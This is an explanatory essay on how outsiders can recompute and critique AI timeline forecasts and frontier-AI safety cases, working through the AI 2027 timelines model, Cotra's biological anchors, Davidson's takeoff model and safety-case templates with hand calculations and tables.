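# Letting outsiders rerun AI forecasts and safety cases from their published inputs

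## What an outsider needs in order to rerun a forecast or a safety case

AI forecasts estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, or how likely they are to cause some harm. Safety cases argue that a particular AI system is safe enough to use in a particular way. People may act on the conclusions of either, but they may not be able to see the inputs. When the inputs are public, outsiders can rerun the work by recomputing the conclusion and finding out what it depends on.

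In 2025 outsiders reran the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of the near future of AI, and found errors in it. The forecasters who built the model dealt with these errors and made a few smaller fixes of their own. According to their *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the changes moved one forecaster's median date for an AI that outdoes the best human programmers from August 2027 to November 2029.

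### The parts of a forecast

A quantitative forecast consists of measured data, input values, equations that connect the values, and judgements. The *AI 2027* model is a convenient example because *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) lists most of the model's inputs in a table, with the reasoning beside each value.

The data came from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a leading model in early 2025, had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success.

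Some input values, such as the 15 minutes, come straight from data like these, but others require judgment. METR's figures gave a doubling time of 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 onward, though the second was based on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic considered both, along with a faster trend on another coding test, and chose 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9. They had no measurement of the horizon an AI would need to count as a superhuman coder, and Lifland's median estimate was 10 years of human work while Jurkovic's was a month and a half.

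The core equation can be worked by hand. A month and a half of work is about 250 hours, which is a thousand times 15 minutes, or ten doublings. At 4.5 months each, ten doublings take 45 months, from March 2025 to the end of 2028. Lifland's 10 years takes a little over sixteen doublings, or about 73 months, which ends in the spring of 2031. The full model adds a median of 4 months for making the system fast and cheap enough, allows for companies having better models in-house than they sell, and speeds up progress as AI starts to help with AI research. It then repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from each input's range to produce a median and an interval instead of a single date.

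Judgement sets many of the inputs, such as the required horizon, and also shapes the final forecast after the model has run. In April 2025 Lifland's two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028, but his "all-things-considered" median was 2030, which he set without a formula to allow for geopolitics, the economy and other factors outside the models.

### The parts of a safety case

Safety cases emerged before modern AI, in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. Safety there had traditionally meant following design rules, but accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt that this was enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It divides a safety case into objectives (what "safe enough" means), arguments,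 evidence and scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). The developer bears the burden of proof, so the system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition from safety engineering that requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case", so good test results do not qualify without an explanation of why they are enough.

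The working parts are claims, arguments and evidence. A fragment adapted from the template for cyberattack risk by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, fits in three lines:

- Claim: the AI system is poor at finding security flaws in software.
- Argument: a system that does badly on a representative set of flaw-finding tasks will also do badly on real software.
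- Evidence: the system scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on such a set of tasks.

The argument replaces a claim that nobody can test directly with one that can be tested, which Goemans and colleagues call substitution. Their other main method is decomposition, which breaks a broad claim into narrower ones. Their full template starts with the claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It divides this into claims about conventional and novel attacks, then into claims about particular attackers and targets, and reaches a test score only several levels down.

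The argument in the fragment depends almost entirely on the tasks being "representative". If they resemble classroom exercises more than real software, the claim could be false even if the score is accurate. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a specific doubt like this, which would invalidate a step of the case if it were true, and a good safety case lists its own defeaters.

### Four ways to rerun a conclusion

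A *reproduction* reruns the authors' method on their own inputs to check whether it gives the published result. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" in this sense, though other fields have used the word for nearly the opposite. Reproductions often fail. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes a large programme in which researchers tried to reproduce results from 143 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. They succeeded at least approximately for 74% of the papers and precisely for 54%.

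A successful rerun shows that the published number follows from the published materials, but not that the number is right. As Simply Statistics' *The Real Reason Reproducible Research is Important* (2014) puts it, "a study can be reproducible and still be wrong". For example, one error in the *AI 2027* code lay in a formula that the authors had intended to write differently. Anyone who ran the code as published would have got the published dates, so a reader could catch the error only by asking whether the formula made sense.

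An *input update* keeps the model and replaces one or more of its values. With METR's 7-month doubling time in the hand calculation above, Jurkovic's ten doublings take 70 months instead of 45, which moves the date from the end of 2028 to the start of 2031. Updates to real models can move the date even further. *AI 2027* says that Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an earlier simulation of AI progress, seems to have had some key parameters badly off, and that correcting them moves its median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. An input update can show how much the conclusion depends on a disputed number, but it doesn't test the equations, so any errors in them also affect the new date.

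A *sensitivity analysis* varies each input in turn and measures how far the result moves. It is often the most useful first step, because a critic can use it to find which inputs are worth disputing. For instance, Lifland and Jurkovic's second method starts with a forecast of when AI systems will reach a very high score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. They had to guess the highest score the test allows, and found that shifting the guess by 0.25 moved the forecast date by about half a year. A dispute over that guess could not, therefore, move a forecast from 2027 to 2040.

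A *reanalysis* applies a different method to the same published data. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) calls this a test of robustness. The best evidence on what to expect from a reanalysis is *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), by Balazs Aczel and 490 co-authors. They took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts test it independently on the original data. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a narrow margin. Far more, 74%, reached the original conclusion, while 24% found no effect or were inconclusive and 2% found the opposite effect.

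Different teams can get widely different estimates from the same data. FORRT's *Understanding Reproductions and Replications*, a handbook chapter on repeating research, describes a project in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds to nearly three times the odds. Twenty teams found a significant positive effect and nine did not. So a reanalysis that disagrees with the original shows that the original result depended partly on choices made in the analysis. It does not refute that result, because someone still has to argue about which choices were better.

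A *structural change* alters the equations or the argument, not only the values put into them. In the hand calculation, every doubling takes 4.5 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, which is a form of superexponential growth, ten doublings take about 29 months. This one assumption moves the date from the end of 2028 to the late summer of 2027, with the same data and starting values. This rerun cannot show which curve is right, and the past data may fit both.

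The line between a structural change and an input update is not always sharp. Lifland's version of the model already includes both curves, with a 45% probability on each and the remaining 10% on slowing growth. Changing those percentages is an input update, but adding a curve that the authors never considered is a structural change.

### Recomputing a forecast, re-arguing a safety case

A forecast combines its parts with arithmetic, so an outsider who changes a value gets a new answer, and the forecasters have to accept that the answer follows even if they dislike the value. Most safety cases connect their parts with a sentence instead. An outsider who has the tasks and access to the model can rerun the test in the three-line fragment above. If the model now beats the apprentice, the case fails. If the model gets the same score as before, the evidence stands, but the rerun doesn't show whether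 the tasks are representative. No calculation can settle that question, so the outsider has to give reasons, and the developer can reply with other reasons.

One could try to assign a level of confidence to each sentence in a safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) did this for a small piece of the same cyber template, with seven components that all had to hold. Being 95% confident in the whole piece required about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. A complete safety case has far more than seven components. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that every one is necessary, so a case with several separate lines of support for the same claim might need less confidence in each component.

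The harder problem is where a figure like 99.3% would come from, since a third party cannot reproduce it if it is one expert's private estimate. Barrett and colleagues suggest having language models make the estimates, using a variation on the Delphi method for pooling expert estimates, so that others could repeat the procedure. The resulting number would be repeatable but could still be wrong. The outside team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming decided against reporting such numbers and graded the evidence in words (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*).

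A safety case can state a numerical target. Buhl and colleagues sketch one in which risk becomes unacceptable at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They offer it only as an illustration, and a month later Goemans and colleagues, including Buhl, published a template that states its threshold in words. They wrote that tying test results to a numerical threshold would suggest a rigour "currently not within reach". That seems right, because an outsider given a score on a set of hacking exercises and a threshold of one in ten million would still have no way to calculate whether the score meets the threshold.

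The contrast also has exceptions among forecasts. Outsiders can recompute the earlier steps of Lifland's forecast, but they can only argue about the final move from 2027 and 2028 to an overall 2030.

### Five questions about any published conclusion

How far an outsider can get depends on what the authors put out. Five questions cover most of it, for forecasts and safety cases alike:

1. Do the authors list all inputs, with values and sources?
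2. Is the formula, code or argument that joins the inputs public?
3. Is the raw data public, or can outsiders still run the tested model and the test tasks?
4. Do the authors record the judgement steps, such as weights and final adjustments?
5. Is the version fixed, and do the authors log changes?

All five criteria concern whether a check is possible, not whether anyone has carried one out. The National Academies make the same distinction. A forecast can meet all five and still contain an error that nobody has looked for.

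A critic cannot update an input that has no source, because they cannot tell whether a newer measurement should replace it. Outsiders also need the code, because a prose description of a method leaves many small choices open. Researchers in the Center for Open Science's programme at least approximately reproduced 91% of the papers that shared both data and code, compared with 38% of those whose dataset they had to rebuild from public sources. The gap probably overstates the effect of sharing itself, because careful authors may also be more likely to share. Only 24% of the 600 papers that the programme assessed had data available, and most were never tested.

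The evidence in a safety case is often a test of one particular model. An outsider can redo the statistics if the scores are published, but needs the tasks and the model itself to find out whether the model would score the same with a different prompt or better tools. Companies withdraw old models, so the model may no longer be available.

Judgement steps are often only partly recorded. Lifland and Jurkovic give the probabilities they placed on each growth curve, so anyone can substitute others. For the final adjustment, they name the kinds of factor they considered and give the resulting dates, but they do not give the number of months each factor contributed, so a reader who thinks they overrated geopolitics cannot remove its effect.

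An outsider also needs to know which version of a forecast they are rerunning, because online forecasts change after publication and a critic and an author can easily end up arguing about different documents. The *Timelines Forecast* page carries dated notes of its edits, including one made four days after release that changed the upper end of a range from 2050 to later than 2050. Without that note, a critic who had quoted 2050 from the original would appear to have misread it.

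## Replacing the growth rates in compute-based timeline models

Some AI forecasts predict that a very capable AI will arrive in the year when developers can afford the computation needed to train it. Ajeya Cotra published the best-known such model in 2020, and Tom Davidson extended it into the Full Takeoff Model in 2023. When an outsider put newer values into Davidson's model, its forecast date moved about ten years earlier. Better growth rates account for about half of that change. The rest comes from a judgement about how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already do.

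### How Cotra's model reaches a date

Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. She wanted to know when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The model counts computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications that a computer performs. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, writes the requirement as a product:

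training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the finished model uses per second of experience. Her central estimate is 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the human brain. P is the model's number of adjustable parameters, with a central estimate of 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. K and α come from research on how much training data larger networks need. H is the "effective horizon", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a model in training did well or badly.

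Cotra calls the horizon length, H, her biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from one second to several years plausible. The computation required is proportional to H, so her median requirement ranges from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP depending on the horizon. She split this range into short, medium and long versions and added three further "anchors" based on a human lifetime of learning, the human genome and the whole of evolution. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, she left 10% of the weight for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

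The distance then closes as companies spend more on their largest training runs, a dollar buys more computation, and better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra capped the total gain from algorithms at between 100-fold and 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor. The cap gets little attention in discussions of her model, but it matters a great deal.

Cotra's medium-horizon anchor shows how the calculation works. Its median requirement is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with the methods of 2020. She assumed that better algorithms would halve this requirement every two years, which brings it to about 5 × 10³³ FLOP by 2025. She expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, and by her 2022 estimate a dollar would then buy 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the run would use 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The requirement is 1.4 million times that, a gap of a little over twenty doublings. Spending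 doubles every 2.5 years, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, and the requirement halves every two years, so the gap shrinks by 1.3 doublings a year and closes in about 16 years, in 2041.

The full model gives later dates, partly because some of its anchors need far more computation. Cotra (2022) recalls in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that the model's median was about 2050 when she first posted it.

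Cotra released nearly everything an outsider could want, including a Python notebook for estimating the compute requirement, a template spreadsheet for calculating the date, and three filled-in copies with her best-guess, conservative and aggressive values. A second notebook covered compute prices and came with its data. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), the post that announced the work, warned of possible errors and linked the model to a forecasting platform where readers could compare their values with other people's. Outside reviews went into a public folder, including the one discussed in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*.

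### What Davidson's model adds

In Cotra's model, AI does not speed up AI research until transformative AI arrives. In Davidson's, weaker systems do part of the work, including research on chips and algorithms, so each generation helps build the next. Once AI can do 6% of the tasks in the economy, investors "wake up" and spending accelerates.

He took his requirement for full automation, 10³⁶ FLOP, from the same range as Cotra's. His main new input is the "effective FLOP gap", the ratio between the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do every cognitive task and that needed for one that can do the easiest 20%. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. His best guess for the gap was 10,000. With his standard settings, his model projects that AI can do 20% of cognitive work in about 2036 and all of it by 2040.

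Davidson published a long report, a short mathematical description, the code and an interactive site where anyone can change the inputs and see how the dates move. He also had the report reviewed, and in one published review, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer called the gap probably the most important input and doubted much of the evidence for it. For instance, the range of computation over which AI went from beginner to champion at Go is weak evidence about the distance between the easiest and the hardest paid work. The reviewer also asked for a test against the past, such as starting the model in 2012 and comparing its predictions for the next ten years with what happened.

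Suppose a critic thinks the hardest tasks need 10³⁹ FLOP rather than Davidson's 10³⁶, but leaves the requirement for 20% automation at 10³². The requirements for easier tasks should not change. But the public code derives the requirement for every level of automation from these two numbers, so the requirement for 5% automation falls from about 4 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and the investment boom arrives about two and a half years earlier. This behaviour is visible in the code but not in the list of inputs, and removing it requires changing the model's structure.

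Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, replaces comparisons with the brain with measured scaling laws, which relate a model's computation to how well it predicts text. It starts with the amount of text a judge would have to read to be 90% sure that an AI, and not a human scientist, had written it. The scaling laws convert that length into a training requirement, and projections of spending, hardware and algorithms convert the requirement into a date, with a median of 2033.

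Epoch released a report, an interactive model and a notebook. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tried the interactive model and found the date fairly sensitive to two inputs that nobody had measured: how much slower human judges are than ideal ones, and the length of text that must pass as human. Epoch later tried to replicate the scaling law, which came from Google DeepMind, and found inconsistencies in the published data. Correcting them shortens the forecast. Epoch's 2025 GATE model links investment in computation to automation and economic growth, and users can change its inputs on an interactive site.

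### Superforecasters' inputs move Cotra's date to 2090

Newer inputs can also move the date later. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks, and some of its questions matched inputs to Cotra's model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the median answers of the superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, into Cotra's spreadsheet. The median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090.

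Converted to growth per year, the inputs compare like this with the Epoch figures that the 2025 update of Davidson's model used:

| Growth per year | Cotra, after 2025 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Epoch AI, as used in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.3x | 1.1x | 2.5x |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3x | 1.2x | 1.35x to 1.6x |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.2x to 1.4x | 1.5x | 3x |
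| Effective compute | 2.1x to 2.5x | 2.0x | about 12x |

Using the superforecasters' figures delays the forecast by forty years, even though their total growth is close to Cotra's. This is partly because they start from a lower point. They expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, whereas Cotra expected $1 billion for 2025, and they also expected less computation per dollar. Together these differences put their starting level of computation about 150 times below hers. The rest of the delay comes from the cap on algorithmic progress. Once algorithms stop improving, only spending and hardware can close the gap, and the superforecasters expected both to grow slowly. Hadshar found that spending growth was the largest source of the difference.

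Some of these inputs soon proved wrong. By 2023, Epoch's estimate of the most expensive training run so far was above the superforecasters' figure for the end of 2024. A follow-up, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, gave little weight to the superforecasters' long-run price forecasts because the near-term ones looked so wrong. The 2090 date is therefore a poor guide to when transformative AI will come, but it shows how much the spreadsheet's result changes when reasonable people choose different inputs.

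### The 2025 update of Davidson's model

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) credits John Crox with the update that moved Davidson's date to about 2030. The update changed the model's growth rate for effective compute and its estimate of what AI could already do.

The growth figure is based mostly on measurements. Epoch had found that each year developers were training their largest models with four to five times as much computation, and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient. Crox multiplied these rates to get roughly 12x a year, while Davidson's settings implied about 2.5x.

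Crox judged that late-2024 systems could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, within a range of 1% to 10%. He had some supporting evidence, since the best models of the time scored about as well on METR's RE-Bench tasks as human researchers given four hours. But no test produced the 2.5% figure, and Crox says it is hard to ground empirically.

He converted it into a compute requirement using Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to full automation takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. Late-2024 systems were at roughly 10²⁷ effective FLOP, so a system that could automate everything would need about 2 × 10³², which is 5,000 times less than Davidson's 10³⁶.

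Without any feedback, growing from 10²⁷ to 2 × 10³², a factor of 200,000, takes 13.3 years at 2.5x a year and 4.9 years at 12x. The table compares hand calculations like these, all starting at the end of 2024, with the dates from Davidson's model.

| Inputs changed | Davidson's model | By hand, no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2040 | 2047 |
| Growth rates only | late 2034 | 2033 |
| Present automation only | 2032 | 2038 |
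| Both | late 2028 | end of 2029 |

Changing only the estimate of present automation, which is a judgment, moves the model's date by about eight years. Changing the measured growth rates moves it by five or six. Someone who accepts Epoch's data but not the argument about present automation gets a date of late 2034. Alexander says in his review that the model gives 2030 when recalculated with Epoch's numbers, but that date also requires changing the estimate of present automation.

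In most rows, feedback makes the model faster than the hand calculation, as expected. The exception is the row with only new growth rates, probably because Davidson limits the share of the world's chips that can go into training. Growth of 12x a year would hit that limit well before the model reached 10³⁶ FLOP.

The forecast date depends less on the 2.5% figure than on the millionfold gap. If we interpolate between Davidson's levels of automation, a value of 1% gives a requirement of about 10³³ FLOP and a value of 10% gives about 3 × 10³¹. At growth of 12x a year, that difference moves the date by less than a year and a half. For the gap, Crox tried values from about 30,000 to 100 million in his scenarios, a range that moves the date by more than three years at the same growth rate. The starting point of 10²⁷ is also uncertain, because he inferred the size of two closed models from their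 prices, and public estimates of training compute can be far off. A tenfold error in the starting point would move the date by about 11 months.

Crox later revised his estimate of late 2028 because he doubted that growth of 12x could last. At that rate, a single developer would be spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres by about 2030. He moved the calculation to his own spreadsheets, which leave out most of Davidson's feedback, and built slowdowns into two of three scenarios. In the central scenario, growth in computation falls from 4x a year to 2.5x by 2030, and full automation still arrives in 2027 or 2028. The aggressive scenario has no slowdown and gives 2026. The conservative scenario combines a severe slowdown with a wider gap and gives 2035. The mean is 2030, which is later than 2028 mainly because of the conservative scenario.

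### Two accounts of the same growth

In his review, Alexander argues that Cotra's date came out some twenty years too late, even though many of her premises held up, because she underestimated algorithmic progress. She and Davidson had assumed about 30% a year, while Epoch's figure was about 200%, the same 3x that Crox used. Alexander and Crox still give different totals for annual growth in effective compute. Alexander has 10.7x against an expected 3.6x, while Crox has 12x against 2.5x.

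The two higher figures both include 3x for algorithms and differ only in the growth of physical computation, which is about 3.6x in Alexander's version and at least 4x in Crox's. Alexander multiplies separate trends in spending, price and the length of training runs, while Crox starts from Epoch's headline figure for total computation. Crox noticed that Epoch's published trends were not quite consistent. Spending growth of 2.6x and hardware gains of 35% multiply to 3.5x, but the headline figure was 4.6x. The choice between the two figures only changes the hand calculation from 4.9 years to 5.2.

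The lower figures matter more. Crox's 2.5x comes from the default settings of Davidson's interactive model, in which computation grows about 1.9x a year and algorithms improve a little over 1.2x. Together these give 2.3x or 2.4x a year, before slow gains in hardware. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 multiply to nearly the same rate. The 3.6x is harder to trace, though it may reflect the early 2020s, when Cotra expected spending to rise faster. The hand calculation gives 9.5 years at 3.6x and 13.3 years at 2.5x.

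The explanation for the shortfall depends on whose figures are used. Counted in doublings, algorithms account for about three quarters of it with Alexander's figures but only a little over half with Crox's. With Crox's figures, most of the remainder comes from developers buying computation faster than the model allowed.

Cotra based her 30% mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the first of them. The computation needed halved about every 16 months, which is efficiency growth of about 70% a year. Cotra expected slower progress towards transformative AI than on a narrow test that many researchers were working on directly, so she lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years. Measured in doublings per year, her adjustment accounts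 for about a third of the gap between 30% and 200%, and the rest is the gap between the paper's 70% and 200%.

The adjustment was also in the wrong direction. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, because hard tasks leave more room for improvement. The reviewer of Davidson's report had suggested a mechanism in which transformers, the design behind today's language models, gain more over an older design as the computation grows. If that pattern holds, a multiplier measured at 10²⁴ FLOP understates the gain at 10³⁶ by a factor of about 150, for that one change of design. A single growth rate could not then describe algorithmic progress, so changing its value would not fully repair the model.

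Newer estimates are higher still. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) puts scores from many tests on one scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. Using 6x instead of 3x, with Crox's growth in physical computation, shortens the 4.9 years to 3.8. An error of this size would have shifted a forecast made in 2020 by many years, but it shifts one made now by about a year, because the remaining distance is shorter and everything else is growing faster.

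### Did one weak input sink the forecast?

Nostalgebraist, a blogger and early critic of Cotra's model, argued that a complicated-looking forecast could depend on one or two numbers that its author had hardly studied. He mainly targeted Moore's law, the long fall in the price of computation, and Alexander thinks he was wrong about that. But he also pointed to algorithmic progress, which he could single out because Cotra had publicly written that she had "spent the least time" on it. Alexander thinks that correcting her number for algorithmic progress alone would have brought her date very close to current forecasts.

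Raising the rate of algorithmic progress to 3x a year brings the forecast date forward only if the cap on that progress is also removed. In the hand calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, Cotra allows algorithms to cut the compute requirement by at most a thousandfold. They reach that limit in about 2040 at her own rate, and in 2026 at 3x a year. After that, spending and hardware have to meet the remaining requirement, and they improve at the same pace as before. If the cap is treated as a hard stop, the date is 2041 at either rate. Without the cap, the date at 3x a year is 2031.

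Hadshar's work supports this. As a check, she adjusted the superforecasters' figure for algorithmic progress the way Cotra had adjusted hers, and the model's output hardly changed. So a critic who corrected only the well-known weak input in Cotra's spreadsheet might well have concluded that it didn't matter. Nostalgebraist was right that a few inputs largely determine the result, but those inputs interact, and a sensitivity analysis that varies one at a time can miss their effect.

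Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher whom Alexander quotes, made the related criticism that the model understated the uncertainty because Cotra gave a range for the computation required but single values for the price of computation and the efficiency of algorithms. Ranges on those inputs would have put more probability on early dates. Her best guess gave a probability of about 8% by 2030.

A commenter on Alexander's review raised the possibility that a date around 2050 was simply what sounded reasonable at a large foundation in 2020, and that if the figure for algorithms had been higher, another input would have been changed to compensate. This could have happened without anyone intending it.

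Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, recalls changing each value in Cotra's spreadsheet at the time to what he believed and getting a median of about 2030. That is about sixty years earlier than the superforecasters' 2090, though both were honest uses of the same spreadsheet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the whole method, took Kokotajlo's result as a sign that people start with an intuition and set the parameters to match. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022 and attributed most of the change to further thought and conversation rather than new events.

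Alexander's defence is that she had little freedom with algorithmic progress, since only one usable study existed. This is a fair point about the study but a weaker one about the adjustment, which she chose freely and which made the date later. But she reported the adjustment and told readers they might prefer the opposite one, which suggests she wasn't protecting a particular answer.

A rerun can't show whether someone chose the inputs to get a particular date, because the spreadsheet gives the same date whatever the reason for its values. It would help to collect the inputs from people who are not looking at the output, and the tournament came close to doing so. In Cotra's model, the superforecasters' inputs imply about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. They evidently had not tuned their inputs to the model, though the inputs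 may have been wrong in other ways.

### How the models answer the five questions

All these models are published with values for their main inputs. Cotra, Davidson and Crox also give their reasoning, and Crox's spreadsheets include the sources for his growth rates. The formulas are public too, but the interactive sites are less useful than they look. Crox found Davidson's site unsuited to fine adjustments, and the graphs on Epoch's Direct Approach site stalled when Convergence Analysis entered values far from the defaults.

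Raw data is good for prices and older models but poor for closed frontier models, for which Crox had to rely on what companies charge.

Outsiders get stuck at the steps that rely on judgement. Cotra says she lengthened the halving times but gives no rule for how much, so Hadshar left the adjustment out of her main comparison. Davidson combined several lines of evidence to estimate his gap, and his reviewer objected that he had averaged figures that were lower bounds. Crox, by contrast, states his 2.5% and its range plainly, so anyone can replace the figure.

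Cotra's report does worst at providing fixed versions. She published it as four online documents and marked them as work in progress that she might edit substantially. A reader of Roodman's review reported that a model linked in the report would no longer open.

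## Checking the code and equations of the AI 2027 timelines model

Updating a model's inputs doesn't test its equations. The best-documented case of outsiders checking a model's equations is the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. Two critics, Peter Johnson and a computational physicist who writes as titotal, prompted changes that made one forecaster's median 27 months later. Almost none of that shift came from new facts about AI. A successor model gave even later dates, but new evidence in 2026 moved them earlier.

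### The April 2025 model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Eli Lifland explains in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. The group published the timelines model alongside the story to show why they thought 2027 was plausible.

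Lifland and Jurkovic define a superhuman coder as an AI agent that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget.

They forecast its arrival in two ways. The first, "time horizon extension", is the method worked through by hand earlier. The second, "benchmarks and gaps", which Lifland trusted more, starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks. It then adds the time needed to reach month-long projects, for which Lifland's median was 18 months, and to close several further gaps. He allowed 3 months for handling large codebases, 6 for working without automatic feedback, 6.9 for becoming fast and cheap enough, and 8.6 for three smaller items, including a catch-all for unknown problems. In both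 methods, AI assistance shortens the total.

The forecasters released a write-up, the simulation code and an offer to pay people who found mistakes. The code is about 300 lines by titotal's count. The write-up describes the method almost entirely in words, so readers who wanted the equations had to work them out from the code. The final "all-things-considered" forecasts had no method to examine, and titotal left them out of the critique.

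### The curve hidden in one sentence

Lifland gave superexponential growth a 45% probability, and Jurkovic gave it 40%. The write-up specifies the curve in one sentence, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal turned that sentence into an equation.

Let T₀ be the length of the first doubling and a the fraction by which each later one shrinks. The time needed for n doublings is a geometric series:

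t = T₀ + T₀(1 − a) + T₀(1 − a)² + … = T₀ · (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

Solving for n and putting it into H = H₀ · 2ⁿ, where H₀ is the starting horizon, gives

H(t) = H₀ · (1 − a·t/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

With a = 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. As t approaches T₀/a, the bracket shrinks to zero, and because the exponent is negative, the horizon goes to infinity. With the model's central values, T₀ = 4.5 months and a = 0.1, this happens after 45 months, regardless of H₀.

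The table shows how many months each curve takes to get from 15 minutes to the forecasters' two thresholds, before any help from AI.

| Doubling time | Jurkovic's threshold, 250 working hours | Lifland's threshold, 20,000 working hours |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 4.5 months | 45 | 73 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 | 37 |

The forecasters' two thresholds differ by a factor of 80. With a constant doubling time, the higher threshold comes 28 months after the lower one, but on the superexponential curve the gap is only 8 months. Choosing the superexponential curve therefore removes most of the effect of their disagreement on the forecast date.

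The result also depends on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Reaching 250 hours takes 36 months if the reduction is 5%, and 20 months if it is 20%. The April version gave no reason for choosing 10% and put no range around it, which titotal found hard to excuse in a model that drew most of its other inputs from ranges. When Lifland added a range in May, his median moved by only a month. A range on both sides of 10% makes some runs faster and others slower, so it can spread the dates out a lot without moving the median much.

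### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

The Reddit user mambo-12345 tested the curve by running the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. At a constant 4.5 months each, those doublings add more than 13 years. On the superexponential curve, going from 15 nanoseconds to 250 hours takes just under 45 months, only about 15 months more than going from 15 minutes. The superexponential runs therefore kept the peak in place, while the other runs moved the median later.

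*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that this test changes one input when it should change two. The forecasters think that how long a doubling takes depends on how capable the AI already is. If today's systems could manage only tasks that take 15 nanoseconds, they would be much further back on the same curve, where each doubling takes far longer.

One can check this by following the curve backwards. If a doubling takes 4.5 months at a 15-minute horizon, and each earlier doubling took longer in the same proportion, then a doubling takes about 16 years at a 15-nanosecond horizon, and the curve reaches infinity about 163 years later. The reply therefore works as a defence of the curve, but it also shows that the code let users change the starting horizon and the doubling time separately, although the forecasters believed the two were linked. In May, Lifland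 added a related warning that users who set a much lower starting horizon should also lower the probability of superexponential growth. Davidson's model had a similar problem, in that raising one requirement made early automation easier.

### Where the curve starts to bend

The nanosecond test doesn't show whether the forecasters had good reason to use this curve. In April 2025 they cited faster progress since 2024, which they admitted rested on few data points, and an intuition that going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from one day to two. They added in a footnote that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. As titotal showed, shorter delays support the opposite conclusion. If companies used to hold models back for seven months and now wait one, the older models existed earlier than their release dates suggest, so progress was slower than it looks.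 The forecasters withdrew the argument.

titotal then fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable values. They matched the data about equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. A further set of six curves, all defensible if one may explain away some of the data, gave these dates for the two thresholds:

| Assumed growth | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
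|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
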